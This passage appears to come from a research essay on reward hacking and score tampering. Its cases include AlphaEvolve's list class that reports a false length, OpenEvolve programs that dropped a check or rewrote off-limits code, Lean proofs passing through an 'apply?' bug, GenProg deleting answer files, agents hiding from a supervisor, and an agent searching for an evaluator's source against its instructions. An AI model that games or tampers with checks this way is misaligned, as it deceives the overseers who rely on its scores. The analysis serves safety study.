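AlphaZero picks its move in proportion to these visits, so it usually records a win and the game ends after one move. Training then raises the network's probability for that move from 5 percent toward 92 percent. Later searches start from the higher probability and give almost every simulation to the same move. Because the player to move can always win immediately, the network also learns to predict +1 in every position, and it learns almost nothing about chess.

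If "record a win" were an available move, AlphaZero's search would treat it exactly as it treats a checkmate in one. The search would need no information about AlphaZero's designers, its training or the purpose of the game to select that move.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a Markov decision process alone does not determine whether an action is tampering. That also depends on which part of the environment the designers regard as the reward function, and on what they assumed the system would leave alone. Everitt and colleagues therefore accept part of the objection that chess with a win button is a different game, which AlphaZero plays well. But if the designers want chess, "record a win" is tampering for the same reason that writing `passed = True` is tampering in the sorting task.

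A more serious objection is that the new move is too easy to find. Suppose recording a win instead required a particular sequence of ordinary moves. With 20 choices per turn, random play would complete a five-turn sequence about once in 3.2 million attempts, so 44 million games might well be enough to discover it. A ten-turn sequence would take around ten trillion attempts. A half-finished sequence earns no reward, so nothing would guide the search towards completing it. A system that could read the game's code might find the same sequence immediately.

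Some of o3's exploits, such as searching the call stack for the grader's answer, look more like the ten-turn sequence than the single move. The thought experiment shows that a system needs no understanding to adopt an exploit it can find by chance, but it may need some to find an elaborate one.

### Causal paths from action to score

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives a formal test for whether a system could have a reason to tamper. The test uses causal influence diagrams, which have three kinds of node: the agent's decision, the utility it is supposed to maximize, and everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means the first can directly affect the second, except that an arrow into the decision shows what the agent can observe.

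Take some variable *X* in the diagram, and suppose the agent could choose an action for its effect on *X* alone, with all its other effects held fixed. If that choice would change the expected utility under every optimal policy, the agent has what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive on *X*. The paper proves that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path

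decision → *X* → utility.

The result covers systems that act over many steps, because the choice of a whole policy can count as the single decision. For tampering, *X* is the reward mechanism, which may be the scoring code, the test file or the clock.

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply this to a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

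*R* = Θ₁ · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ₂ · (rocks in the goal area).

The designer wants the agent to collect only diamonds, so the diamond weight Θ₁ should be +1 and the rock weight Θ₂ should be −1. But each weight is also a tile on the grid, and it switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on it. An optimal agent sets both weights to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

This agent tampers even though it can only walk around a grid, which gives it far fewer moves than AlphaZero has. *REALab* (2020) describes a simulated world in which tampering arises from ordinary physics. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) used this platform for experiments that stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so an agent that pushed one block changed its own feedback.

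For AlphaZero, the only path runs

- move → position → result.

The scoring rules also have an arrow to the result, but no arrow leads from a move to the rules. For a coding agent on the sorting task, there are at least three paths:

- command → `solution.py` → test verdict
- command → `test.py` → test verdict
- command → `solution.py` → clock function → measured time.

The first is the one the developer had in mind, and the other two go through the grader.

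A model that never sees the tests and can only submit a program may still be able to tamper with the grader. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained seven open-weight models on programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. The models saw only the problem statement, but their submissions could still affect the grader by redefining equality (as o3 did), calling `sys.exit` to stop the program early, or using `conftest.py`, a configuration file that the testing tool loads automatically.

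AlphaZero comes close to what *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls a dualistic agent, one that exists outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels. A coding agent's submission, by contrast, often runs on the same machine as its grader and sometimes in the same process. Whether AlphaZero's successors in mathematics and code can alter their own scores also depends on what their building blocks can affect.

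A missing path rules out an incentive to tamper, but a path that is present only makes one possible. It doesn't show how strong the incentive is or whether a particular system will ever act on it. These conclusions also depend on the diagram being correct. One drawn from the Super Mario manual, for example, would have left out the arrow from the controller to the game's memory. Judging by its design, AlphaZero very plausibly has no such hidden arrow, but this is still an assumption about the code.

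An incentive in this sense is also different from an intention. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from controlling a variable. AlphaZero with the extra move would have the incentive, whether or not it makes sense to speak of its intentions.

### Go programs that lose on the scoring rules

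One of the attacks on Go programs wins through a quirk of computer scoring, without tampering with the score. The target was KataGo, a free program trained by AlphaZero's method. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary used a similar search, but predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network. It could place stones or pass, like any other player.

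The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It lost even to amateurs. Against KataGo, it secured one corner, left stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled, and got KataGo to pass. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game.

Human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and taken them off the board, and KataGo would have won. Computer Go generally uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a program can apply without that agreement, and AlphaZero's training used them too. The stray stones therefore stayed on the board, and KataGo got no points for the territory around them. Wang and colleagues had switched off the settings that make KataGo play more like a human, which some people suspected had made it pass early. KataGo had also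 trained on the rules under which it lost.

The adversary did not tamper with anything. Its moves changed the board, and the scoring program correctly applied its rules to the final position. The adversary's move affects KataGo's reply, which affects the final position and the score. The adversary can therefore have an incentive to control KataGo's reply, which it did by getting KataGo to pass, but it cannot have an incentive to control the rules, which its moves do not affect. The scoring check was protected from tampering but incomplete by the standards of human Go.

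Whether the wins count as reward hacking depends on what the designer wanted. Wang and colleagues wanted a program that beats KataGo, and they got one. A designer who used wins over KataGo to measure general skill at Go would have been badly misled.

Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by barring KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the outcome, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against this protected version, and it found a weakness unrelated to scoring. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Against the original KataGo, the new adversary won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won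 72 percent of 50 games.

For most of a typical game, KataGo's network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at over 99 percent, often until one move before the capture. The network's prediction, *v*, was wrong, and the search failed to correct it, but the game's result, *z*, was accurate. KataGo's developers later started 0.08 percent of its training games from positions of this kind, after which the adversary hardly ever won. After further training, the adversary won 47 percent of games against the updated KataGo, which was searching 4,096 positions per move.

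AlphaZero probably shares this kind of weakness. Wang and colleagues cite work by Timbers and others, who trained a similar attacker against a replica of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90 percent of games when the replica played without search and 65 percent when the replica ran 800 simulations per move.

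## What happened when search systems were set to write programs and proofs?

After AlphaZero, DeepMind applied the same kind of search to matrix multiplication, sorting and mathematical proof. DeepMind and others then put a language model inside a search loop and let it write ordinary code, which widened the range of possible actions. These systems fall between AlphaZero and today's coding agents.

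### AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaProof

AlphaTensor (2022) looks for ways to multiply two matrices, which are tables of numbers, using as few multiplications as possible. For a given matrix size, the problem can take the form of a tensor *T*, here a three-dimensional block of numbers. On each turn AlphaTensor chooses three short lists of small whole numbers, **u**, **v** and **w**, and the game replaces the block with

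*T* − **u** ⊗ **v** ⊗ **w**,

where the entry of **u** ⊗ **v** ⊗ **w** at position (*i*, *j*, *k*) is *uᵢvⱼwₖ*. Every turn costs a point, and AlphaTensor pays a further penalty if the block still has nonzero entries when the turns run out. If it clears the block in *R* turns, its choices describe a method with *R* multiplications. For 4×4 matrices, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, it found a method with 47. The previous best, from Strassen's 1969 algorithm, needs 49.

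This check is complete because an empty block proves that the method works for every pair of matrices of that size. In one version of the experiment, DeepMind also scored each method by its running time on a particular chip. AlphaTensor could change the measured time only by choosing different numbers, which would give a faster or slower method.

AlphaDev (2023) worked on a task similar to the sorting task described earlier, but with a closed action space. It builds a short routine by adding one assembly instruction at a time. Assembly instructions are a processor's elementary operations, such as comparing two numbers or copying one. AlphaDev's score depends on correct outputs for test inputs and on either the routine's length or its measured speed.

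For short lists, such tests can be complete too. A routine that only compares and copies numbers treats 3, 1, 2 the same as 30, 10, 20, so only the order of the inputs matters. Three numbers have 13 possible orderings, counting ties, and five have 541, few enough for a machine to test them all. The earlier `sort_list` had to handle lists of any length, which no three tests could cover. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) recounts that AlphaTensor and AlphaDev both beat human-designed algorithms.

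AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small open system that follows AlphaProof's search closely. A state is the list of statements still to prove, and an action is a tactic, a command that proves a statement or splits it into simpler ones. In a proof by induction, for example, one tactic produces a base case and an inductive step, and the system has to prove both. Lean runs each tactic immediately, and the search discards any that fail. A finished proof earns a reward of −*d*, where *d* is the depth of the tree of steps, so shallower proofs score higher.

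No exploit by AlphaTensor, AlphaDev or AlphaProof is widely known, but, as with AlphaZero, the designs are better evidence than the lack of reports. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev choose from fixed options that give them no evident route to the scoring code. AlphaProof is harder to classify because its actions are Lean tactics, which are written as text, and some of them are very powerful. The tactic `native_decide` answers a question by compiling and running code, and Lean then trusts the result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that bugs in that process have produced proofs of false statements.

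### Proofs that Lean wrongly accepted

Lean's kernel is the small program that checks finished proofs. Other software passes proofs to the kernel and reports the result. A bug in that software let some provers get credit for incomplete proofs.

The bug involved `apply?`, a search aid listing known theorems that might help with the current step. A person drafting a proof is supposed to replace it with one of its suggestions. *LeanTree* (2025) explains that an `apply?` left in the finished proof means the same as `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing step. Lean normally warns that a proof relies on `sorry`. In versions before 4.20.0, `apply?` could suppress the warning, and Lean reported success for a theorem that the kernel had never properly checked.

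Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. One was for a problem from miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly olympiad mathematics. The other two, by the smaller version of the model, were for problems from the Putnam, a university competition.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) examines another Putnam attempt by the smaller model, made during a tree search. The proof looks like a normal induction, but its inductive step falls back on `apply?` if two ordinary tactics fail. The proof compiled, and an automatic scan for `sorry` found nothing because the word does not appear in it. However, Lean's list of the theorem's assumptions included the marker for a missing step.

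The proof didn't change Lean, so this was not test tampering. The check was incomplete, and an unfinished proof passed it.

Whether training taught the model to do this is less clear. *LeanTree* suggests that the smaller model may have learned to exploit `apply?` while the larger one did not, which could explain why the smaller one did better on some problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues go further and predict that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases reward, but a handful of proofs can't establish that. The model may have first picked up `apply?` from human drafts and then been rewarded in training whenever the bug let it through.

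Kripner and Straka also found that their Lean interface accepted some invalid proofs, and they now recheck every proof as standalone code. Their prover is a small model trained on mathematical text and Lean code, so it had little opportunity to learn how developers train and test AI. If its search produced those proofs, it did so without situational awareness.

Even a perfect kernel can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. An early version of one problem in the benchmark CombiBench required that no number smaller than *N* be a period of a certain sequence. Under the definition used, 0 was a period of every sequence, so the requirement contradicted itself. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could finish the problem in a few words without any combinatorics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and confirmed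 398 defects, including false statements and contradictory assumptions.

### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve search for programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe AlphaEvolve's loop:

1. Keep a population of programs, beginning with a few simple ones.
2. Show some of the better ones to a language model and ask for modified versions.
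3. Run each new program and score it with an evaluator, which the user usually supplies.
4. Use the highest scorers as the basis for the next round.

FunSearch evolves a single Python function of up to about 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve a whole file of several hundred lines in any language. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve's programs usually search for an answer instead of containing one. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several.

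The language model in these systems usually has no tools. It receives earlier programs with their scores and returns new code in a single reply. The evaluator then runs that code, so the action space is open even though the model doesn't run commands itself.

### A positivity check with gaps

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One cause was a leaky verifier. Many of their problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but a verifier that tests only certain points can miss violations between them.

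An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the task is to find the largest *a* for which

*f*(*x*) = 1 + *a* cos(20π*x*)

is never negative for *x* between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 1. At *x* = 0.05 the cosine is −1 and *f* = 1 − *a*, which is negative for any larger *a*. Now suppose the verifier tests only *x* = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The cosine is +1 at all of these points, so *f* is 1 + *a* there, and the verifier accepts any positive *a*. With *a* = 1,000, the function equals 1,001 at every tested point and drops to −999 halfway between them.

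A program that gradually raised *a* would go past 1 without changing the verifier's output. It would need no information about the verifier and would not alter it, so this is reward hacking without tampering. A verifier that calculated a lower bound for *f* between the tested points would prevent this.

Missing data can create a similar loophole. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a metric that counted a missing response as a success. AlphaEvolve raised its score by causing non-responses until the researchers changed the metric.

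### A list with a false length

AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function, but it has found ways to change what that function measures. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length.

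In Python this takes three lines:

```python
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1_000_000
```

Suppose the task is to find as many points as possible that satisfy some rule. The evaluator checks each point in the answer and uses `len(answer)` as the score. A `Points` list with three valid points would score a million, because `len` returns a million for it.

The trick closely resembles o3's tensor with redefined equality, and it counts as test tampering for the same reason. An evaluator that accepted only plain data, such as numbers in a text file, would not have this weakness.

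Bäuerle and colleagues quote the user's description without the code or a rate, so this case is weaker evidence than METR's records of o3. Earlier users inside Google DeepMind had already seen programs return an unexpected type of object to fool the evaluation function. The team had added a second AI system that looks for known loopholes before an experiment starts, but new ones still turned up often during the study. Bäuerle and colleagues think the hacks can be especially ingenious because a language model writes the code.

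### Five missing characters

The exploit in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took no ingenuity. A language model keeps a key-value (KV) cache of information about each token (roughly, each word) it has read. This cache takes up a lot of memory for long texts, so Poudel and colleagues evolved programs that choose which tokens to keep. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source program modeled on AlphaEvolve, with a fairly small Qwen model writing the changes.

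Each program rates the tokens and should then return the *k* best. The original code did this in one line:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
```

The function `argpartition` rearranges the token numbers so that the *k* best come last, and `[-k:]` selects those. In two of four runs, the model produced a version that lacked `[-k:]` and so returned every token. The evaluator didn't check how many tokens came back.

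These two programs were supposed to discard 88 percent of the cache but discarded nothing. They scored 95.6 on a test of long-text tasks, where the model scores 95.7 with its full cache. After Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters, they scored 68.2 and 27.0.

The same thing happened in a longer run, even though the line was now in a part of the file that comments marked as off limits. By round 1,073, the run had found a real solution that scored about 90.7. By round 1,264, that solution had been replaced as the best by a program with the off-limits line rewritten, which scored 95.6. OpenEvolve never enforced the markers, so it applied edits anywhere in the file.

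Deleting `[-k:]` in the first runs was reward hacking that exploited an incomplete check. The later rewrite is closer to tampering, because it altered code that the researchers had assumed would stay fixed. It isn't clear that the model disobeyed an instruction, because Poudel and colleagues write in one place that the prompt never mentioned the off-limits region, and in another that it told the model which part to edit. This run also used a version of the model that doesn't reason before answering. A careless deletion is enough to explain the new program, which the search kept because it scored high.

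### Giving the program writer access to files

Some newer systems replace the single request with a coding agent that can read files and run code before it submits a program. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same models. The task was to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

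A short calculation shows which scores are impossible. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so π(*r*₁² + … + *r*₂₆²) ≤ 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(*r*₁ + … + *r*₂₆)² ≤ 26(*r*₁² + … + *r*₂₆²) ≤ 26/π ≈ 8.28,

so the sum of the radii is at most about 2.88. AlphaEvolve's best was 2.6358.

Ishibashi and colleagues ran each combination twice with the same budget of tokens. Their agent system, Vesper, has an optional detector for hacks, which was off in these runs:

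| Program writer | Model | Programs per run | Highest score recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper (agent with file access) | GPT-5.2-codex | 452 | above 10,000,000,000 |
| OpenEvolve (single request) | GPT-5.2-codex | 1,510 | 2.541 |
| Vesper (agent with file access) | GPT-5.1-codex-mini | 110 | 2.636 |
| OpenEvolve (single request) | GPT-5.1-codex-mini | 1,487 | 2.481 |

Only the stronger model with file access produced an impossible score. The same model produced none through single requests, despite writing more than three times as many programs, so its knowledge alone was not enough. The weaker model produced none even with file access. When the detector was on, it flagged 7.8 percent of the stronger model's programs and none of the weaker model's. The weaker model wrote only about 100 programs, but at the same rate about eight of them would have been hacks, so its smaller output probably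 doesn't explain the difference.

The results come from one task and two runs per combination. Vesper differs from OpenEvolve both in file access and in letting its agents test and correct their work over many steps. Ishibashi and colleagues don't describe how the impossible scores arose. Vesper's agents could have edited the evaluation code, which is in the folder they start from, or found a gap in its checks.

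In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with a similar system. Their agents used three inexpensive models from DeepSeek, Zhipu (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen) to write rules for packing items into bins and scheduling jobs on machines. When a program crashed during scoring, the agent received an error report, which included the evaluator's location on the computer in 120 of 131 failed evaluations. Peng and colleagues searched the recorded code and the models' reasoning from all 90 runs and found that no program or script had used this location, although no operating-system barrier prevented it.

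The agents sometimes misbehaved in those runs. One had a limited number of scored attempts and no tool for running experiments. It tested about 150 rules inside a program that it crashed on purpose, then read the rankings in the error message. In three other cases, an agent tried and failed to work out the hidden test cases from its scores, for example by trying many random seeds.

On a second kind of task, finding the equation behind a set of data, some agents did use the exposed location. In one run, which Peng and colleagues later replaced, programs followed the path to the training data, loaded it, and sent back their calculations in error messages. In another, an agent's script searched the computer for the evaluator's source code and tried to import it, although the agent's instructions were to stay in its own folder. The attempt failed, and the agent didn't try again. Peng and colleagues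 found no attempt to alter a score in any of these runs.

The difference from Vesper may be partly due to the tasks. In bin packing, a program only rates the available bins, and the evaluator places the item in the highest-rated one. As long as the program does nothing else, its output can only select a legal placement, much as AlphaZero selects a legal move. In circle packing, the program returns a finished arrangement, and the evaluator has to catch every way it could be invalid. The models also differed, and Peng and colleagues did not test their system with stronger ones.

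### What the language model contributes

In the evolutionary systems, a language model proposes programs and a simple rule keeps the ones that score highest. An exploit can therefore take over a run even if the model hardly ever writes one. Suppose one program in 10,000 contains an exploit by accident. The chance that at least one appears among *n* programs is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ,

which is about 63 percent for 10,000 programs and 95 percent for 30,000. AlphaEvolve can generate tens of thousands of programs in one experiment. If the exploit earns the top score, the search keeps it and builds on it. Exploits in these systems are thus poor evidence that the model tends to cheat, let alone that it understands it is cheating.

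Exploits differ in how much programming knowledge they require. A random edit could delete `[-k:]`, and a numerical search could find the gaps in the positivity check. But random changes to characters would almost never produce a list with a false length, because that takes a working class with a new `__len__` method. A language model has been trained on many such classes in ordinary code, so it could write one without any information that it is being scored.

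None of these studies measured situational awareness, so they can't rule out that it contributed. Ishibashi and colleagues come closest to separating the possible causes, because the same model behaved differently with and without file access. But file access gave the agents more ways to act and let them read how the evaluator works, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

The studies also give conflicting hints about stronger models. Poudel and colleagues recommend models that reason before answering, which they expect to be more likely to respect limits that the software doesn't enforce, but they didn't test this. In the circle-packing experiment, the stronger model produced the hacks. Both could be true, since a stronger model may be better at following rules it knows about and also better at finding gaps the rules don't cover.

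## Can a system tamper with its score without knowing anything about its situation?

A language model writes AlphaEvolve's programs, and it may have been trained on a lot of text about how developers test AI. Earlier optimizers weren't trained on any text, yet some produced exploits much like those METR later found in o3. The closest match is GenProg, a research tool from 2009 that repairs buggy software by making random changes and keeping the ones that help.

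### How GenProg repairs a program

GenProg needs a program with a bug and a few tests. One test triggers the bug, so the program fails it. The program passes the others, which cover things it should go on doing. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *GenProg*, describe a loop that resembles animal breeding:

1. Make 40 copies of the program, each with random changes.
2. Run the tests on every copy. Passing an ordinary test earns one point, and passing the bug test earns ten.
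3. Discard the copies that score zero, and choose parents from the rest, with better odds for higher scores.
4. Pair up the parents, exchange everything after a random cutoff point, and make further random changes.
5. Return to step 2. Stop when a copy passes every test, or after ten generations.

Each random change, or mutation, affects one statement, roughly a line of code. GenProg deletes the statement, swaps it with another, or inserts a copy of another after it. The other statement comes from the same program, so GenProg only rearranges existing code. It concentrates on statements that run in the bug test but not in the ordinary tests.

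The search gets only a record of which statements the tests ran and how many points each copy earned. The search has no information about what the program is for, what a test is, or whether anyone will judge the result.

A high score doesn't guarantee a good repair. Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, gives an early example in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. A web server had a security hole in its code for POST requests, which send data to a site. The five ordinary tests covered other requests, such as those for pages, so GenProg removed the POST feature and still passed every test. When the developers added a sixth test, GenProg found a good repair.

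### Empty lists, deleted answers and sleeping programs

Three of GenProg's exploits have close counterparts among today's coding agents.

| What GenProg's program did | Why it scored well | Tampering? | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned an empty list | The test checked only that the output was in order | No | Special-casing answers to weak tests |
| Deleted the files of correct answers | The grader gave full marks when the files were missing | Yes | o3 replacing the function that judged its Rust answers |
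| Slept forever | The limit counted only processor time | No | o3 doing the slow work before the timer started |

The empty list came from a trial by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which gave GenProg a faulty sorting program. Applied to the earlier `sort_list`, the laboratory's test would look like this:

```python
out = sort_list(x)
passed = all(a <= b for a, b in zip(out, out[1:]))
```

The second line compares each number with the next. An empty list has no numbers to compare, so it passes. A complete check would also confirm that the output contains all the original numbers.

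The file deletion happened in experiments on assembly code. The grader compared each program's output with a correct answer stored in a text file. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that after several generations many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the grader then gave full marks to that program and to all the others.

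This was test tampering, since the program raised its score by changing the grader's data. But selection probably did not favor the program for it. The single accidental deletion ruined the run because every program scored perfectly once the files were gone.

The evidence for the deletion is first-hand but thin. Weimer lists it in his talk and also co-authored the collection, so the two reports are not independent. Neither report identifies the instruction that removed the files. Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010), which doesn't mention the deletion. The paper does warn that its mutations include no safety checks and can make a program execute arbitrary code, so Schulte and colleagues ran the tests inside a virtual machine.

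The sleeping programs got around a limit on processor time, which was meant to catch programs stuck in endless loops. A sleeping program does no computing, so it never reaches the limit. Processor time was measured accurately, but it was the wrong thing to measure. In another case, two pieces of testing software interpreted an error code differently, so a crash registered as a pass, and GenProg produced a program that always crashed.

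Other programs had drastic effects outside the tests without any apparent benefit to their scores. Weimer mentions programs that killed the command shell running them, used up memory until Linux shut down GenProg, or emailed the developers so often that Amazon suspected spam. GenProg's mutations are simple, but the programs they produce run on a real computer, so its action space is open enough to allow tampering.

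### Radios, box surfing and other exploits of the environment

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal. Some of the successful circuits worked as radio receivers, passing on signals from nearby computers instead of generating their own. The output did oscillate, so the circuits had exploited an incomplete check without tampering with the measurement.

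Games provide similar cases. Researchers describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft that left the area they were supposed to control, and the game's built-in AI then fought for them. The CheatBench agents did something similar when they requested moves from a chess engine. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, seekers learned to exploit the simulator's physics by climbing onto a box and moving it while standing on top, which carried them over walls. In both StarCraft and hide-and-seek, the agents won by means the designers hadn't foreseen, but they didn't alter the scoring.

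A tic-tac-toe program from a 1997 university class is harder to classify. The game was five-in-a-row on an endless board, and the program had evolved to open with a move very far from the center. Its opponents expanded their stored copies of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. According to Lehman and colleagues, the program could only name squares on the board, so its action space was nearly as narrow as AlphaZero's. Its legal move still had an effect outside the game, but that effect was on the opponents and not the referee, so it was not test tampering under the definition used here.

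### A bucket that makes every tomato look watered

Controlled experiments avoid some of the uncertainty of these stories. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small grids in which an agent can only move up, down, left or right. In one grid, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. At each step, every watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out, and the agent earns a reward for each plant that looks watered.

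One square holds a bucket. When the agent steps there, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered to the agent, although the plants don't change. A separate score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that are actually watered.

An agent gets more reward by standing in the bucket square than by watering the plants, because the bucket square gives the maximum reward at every step. With ten plants, for example, about one would dry out every three steps, so an agent walking around to water them would usually have some dry plants in view.

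Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They repeated this from 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. The agents were small neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, and their only input was a grid of numbers. Both algorithms learned to alter their observations instead of watering the plants.

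This is tampering because the agents interfered with the information that determined their reward, as altering the timer does in the sorting task. The agents also learned this behavior through training, unlike GenProg's deletion. Leike and colleagues fairly object to calling it misbehavior, because the agent cannot tell whether the bucket is a trick or a clever sprinkler. Their objection supports the view that tampering does not require awareness, since the agents tampered without any representation of what the designer wanted.

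The designers put the bucket there and made it easy to reach, so the result is weak evidence of how often tampering would occur elsewhere. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) later reused these grids with language models.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

DeepMind's REALab, the simulated world in which blocks store an agent's feedback, allowed a comparison between ways of training. In the simplest design, the reward is the position of an offset block minus the position of a base block. To record a reward *r*, the simulator places the offset block at *b* + *r*, where *b* is the base block's original position. If the agent has meanwhile moved the base block five units back, the reading becomes

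(*b* + *r*) − (*b* − 5) = *r* + 5.

Every later reward is then five units too high. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* explains that moving the offset block affects only the next reading, because the simulator then puts the block back.

The task was to collect apples in a large room. Small apples were worth 1 point. A large apple, behind a door that the agent could unlock by standing on a sensor, was worth 10. *REALab* describes three agents that received different feedback through the blocks:

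- **Reward.** This agent learned from the points it appeared to earn. It went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples.
- **Demonstrations.** At each step the blocks showed what a skilled player would do, and the agent learned to copy it. It collected apples and left the blocks alone, though it did somewhat worse than the player it copied.
- **Advice.** The blocks held a rating of the agent's latest action, and the agent tried to get the highest rating at each step. It mostly collected apples, but when an apple brought it right beside a block, it picked the block up and carried it.

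The agents had no information that they were in an experiment, and all of them could move the blocks. They differed in the feedback they received and in how training used it. The advice agent considered only the immediate effect of each action, so it didn't walk across the room to reach a block. The training method therefore matters too, although these are descriptions of behavior on one simple task, not measured rates.

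*REALab* also cautions that there is no principled way to separate active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback intact. For example, an agent could knock a block over while exploring. Repeatedly carrying blocks while ignoring apples is hard to explain as an accident, but GenProg's single file deletion could easily have been one.

### Behaving differently during a test

Simple optimizers have also learned to behave differently when tested, which might look like awareness if a language model did it. Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in populations of self-copying programs, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

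Lehman and colleagues recount that copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones. After that, the programs only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them passed the test by chance and copied quickly afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds through each program's line of descent.

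One of the grids built by Leike and colleagues produced a similar result. The agent lost 30 points for taking a shortcut to the goal when a supervisor was present, and nothing when the supervisor was absent. The supervisor appeared in half of the episodes, chosen at random, and the agent could see whether it was there. The designers wanted the agent to take the long way every time. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

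In both experiments, some input distinguished the test from the rest of the system's experience, and the system benefited from behaving differently when that input appeared. A system can learn to do this without a concept of a test, as long as it can detect the difference and has enough experience of the consequences.

### Does this rule out awareness as a requirement?

The tomato agents show, under controlled conditions, that a system can tamper with its score without situational awareness. GenProg is a less certain example that nobody planned. Anthropic claims in *Sycophancy to subterfuge* that a model must know it is in training even to consider tampering. The tomato agents tampered without considering anything, so this claim can apply only to models that deliberate about tampering.

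The GenProg stories show that blind optimizers can tamper with their scores, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Critics often point out that the stories are collected anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened, and researchers tend to fix such bugs without reporting them, so the true frequency could be higher or lower than the collection suggests.

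GenProg has something close to a base rate for exploiting incomplete checks. Its developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real software. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found that GenProg had produced correct patches for only two defects. For 37 of the 55, no patch gave the right output even on the developers' own test inputs. GenProg had accepted these patches because some tests checked only whether the program finished without reporting an error. Of the 110 patches that gave the right outputs, 104 amounted to removing a single piece of functionality.

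Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and repeated the runs that had produced them. GenProg produced no patches this time. The better tests blocked the false repairs, and GenProg found no real ones, possibly because its rearrangements of existing code included no correct repair for those defects. When an optimizer can't do the task and the check is weak, most of its successes will be exploits, regardless of what it knows. However, none of these exploits is tampering, so the figures don't measure how often tampering occurs.

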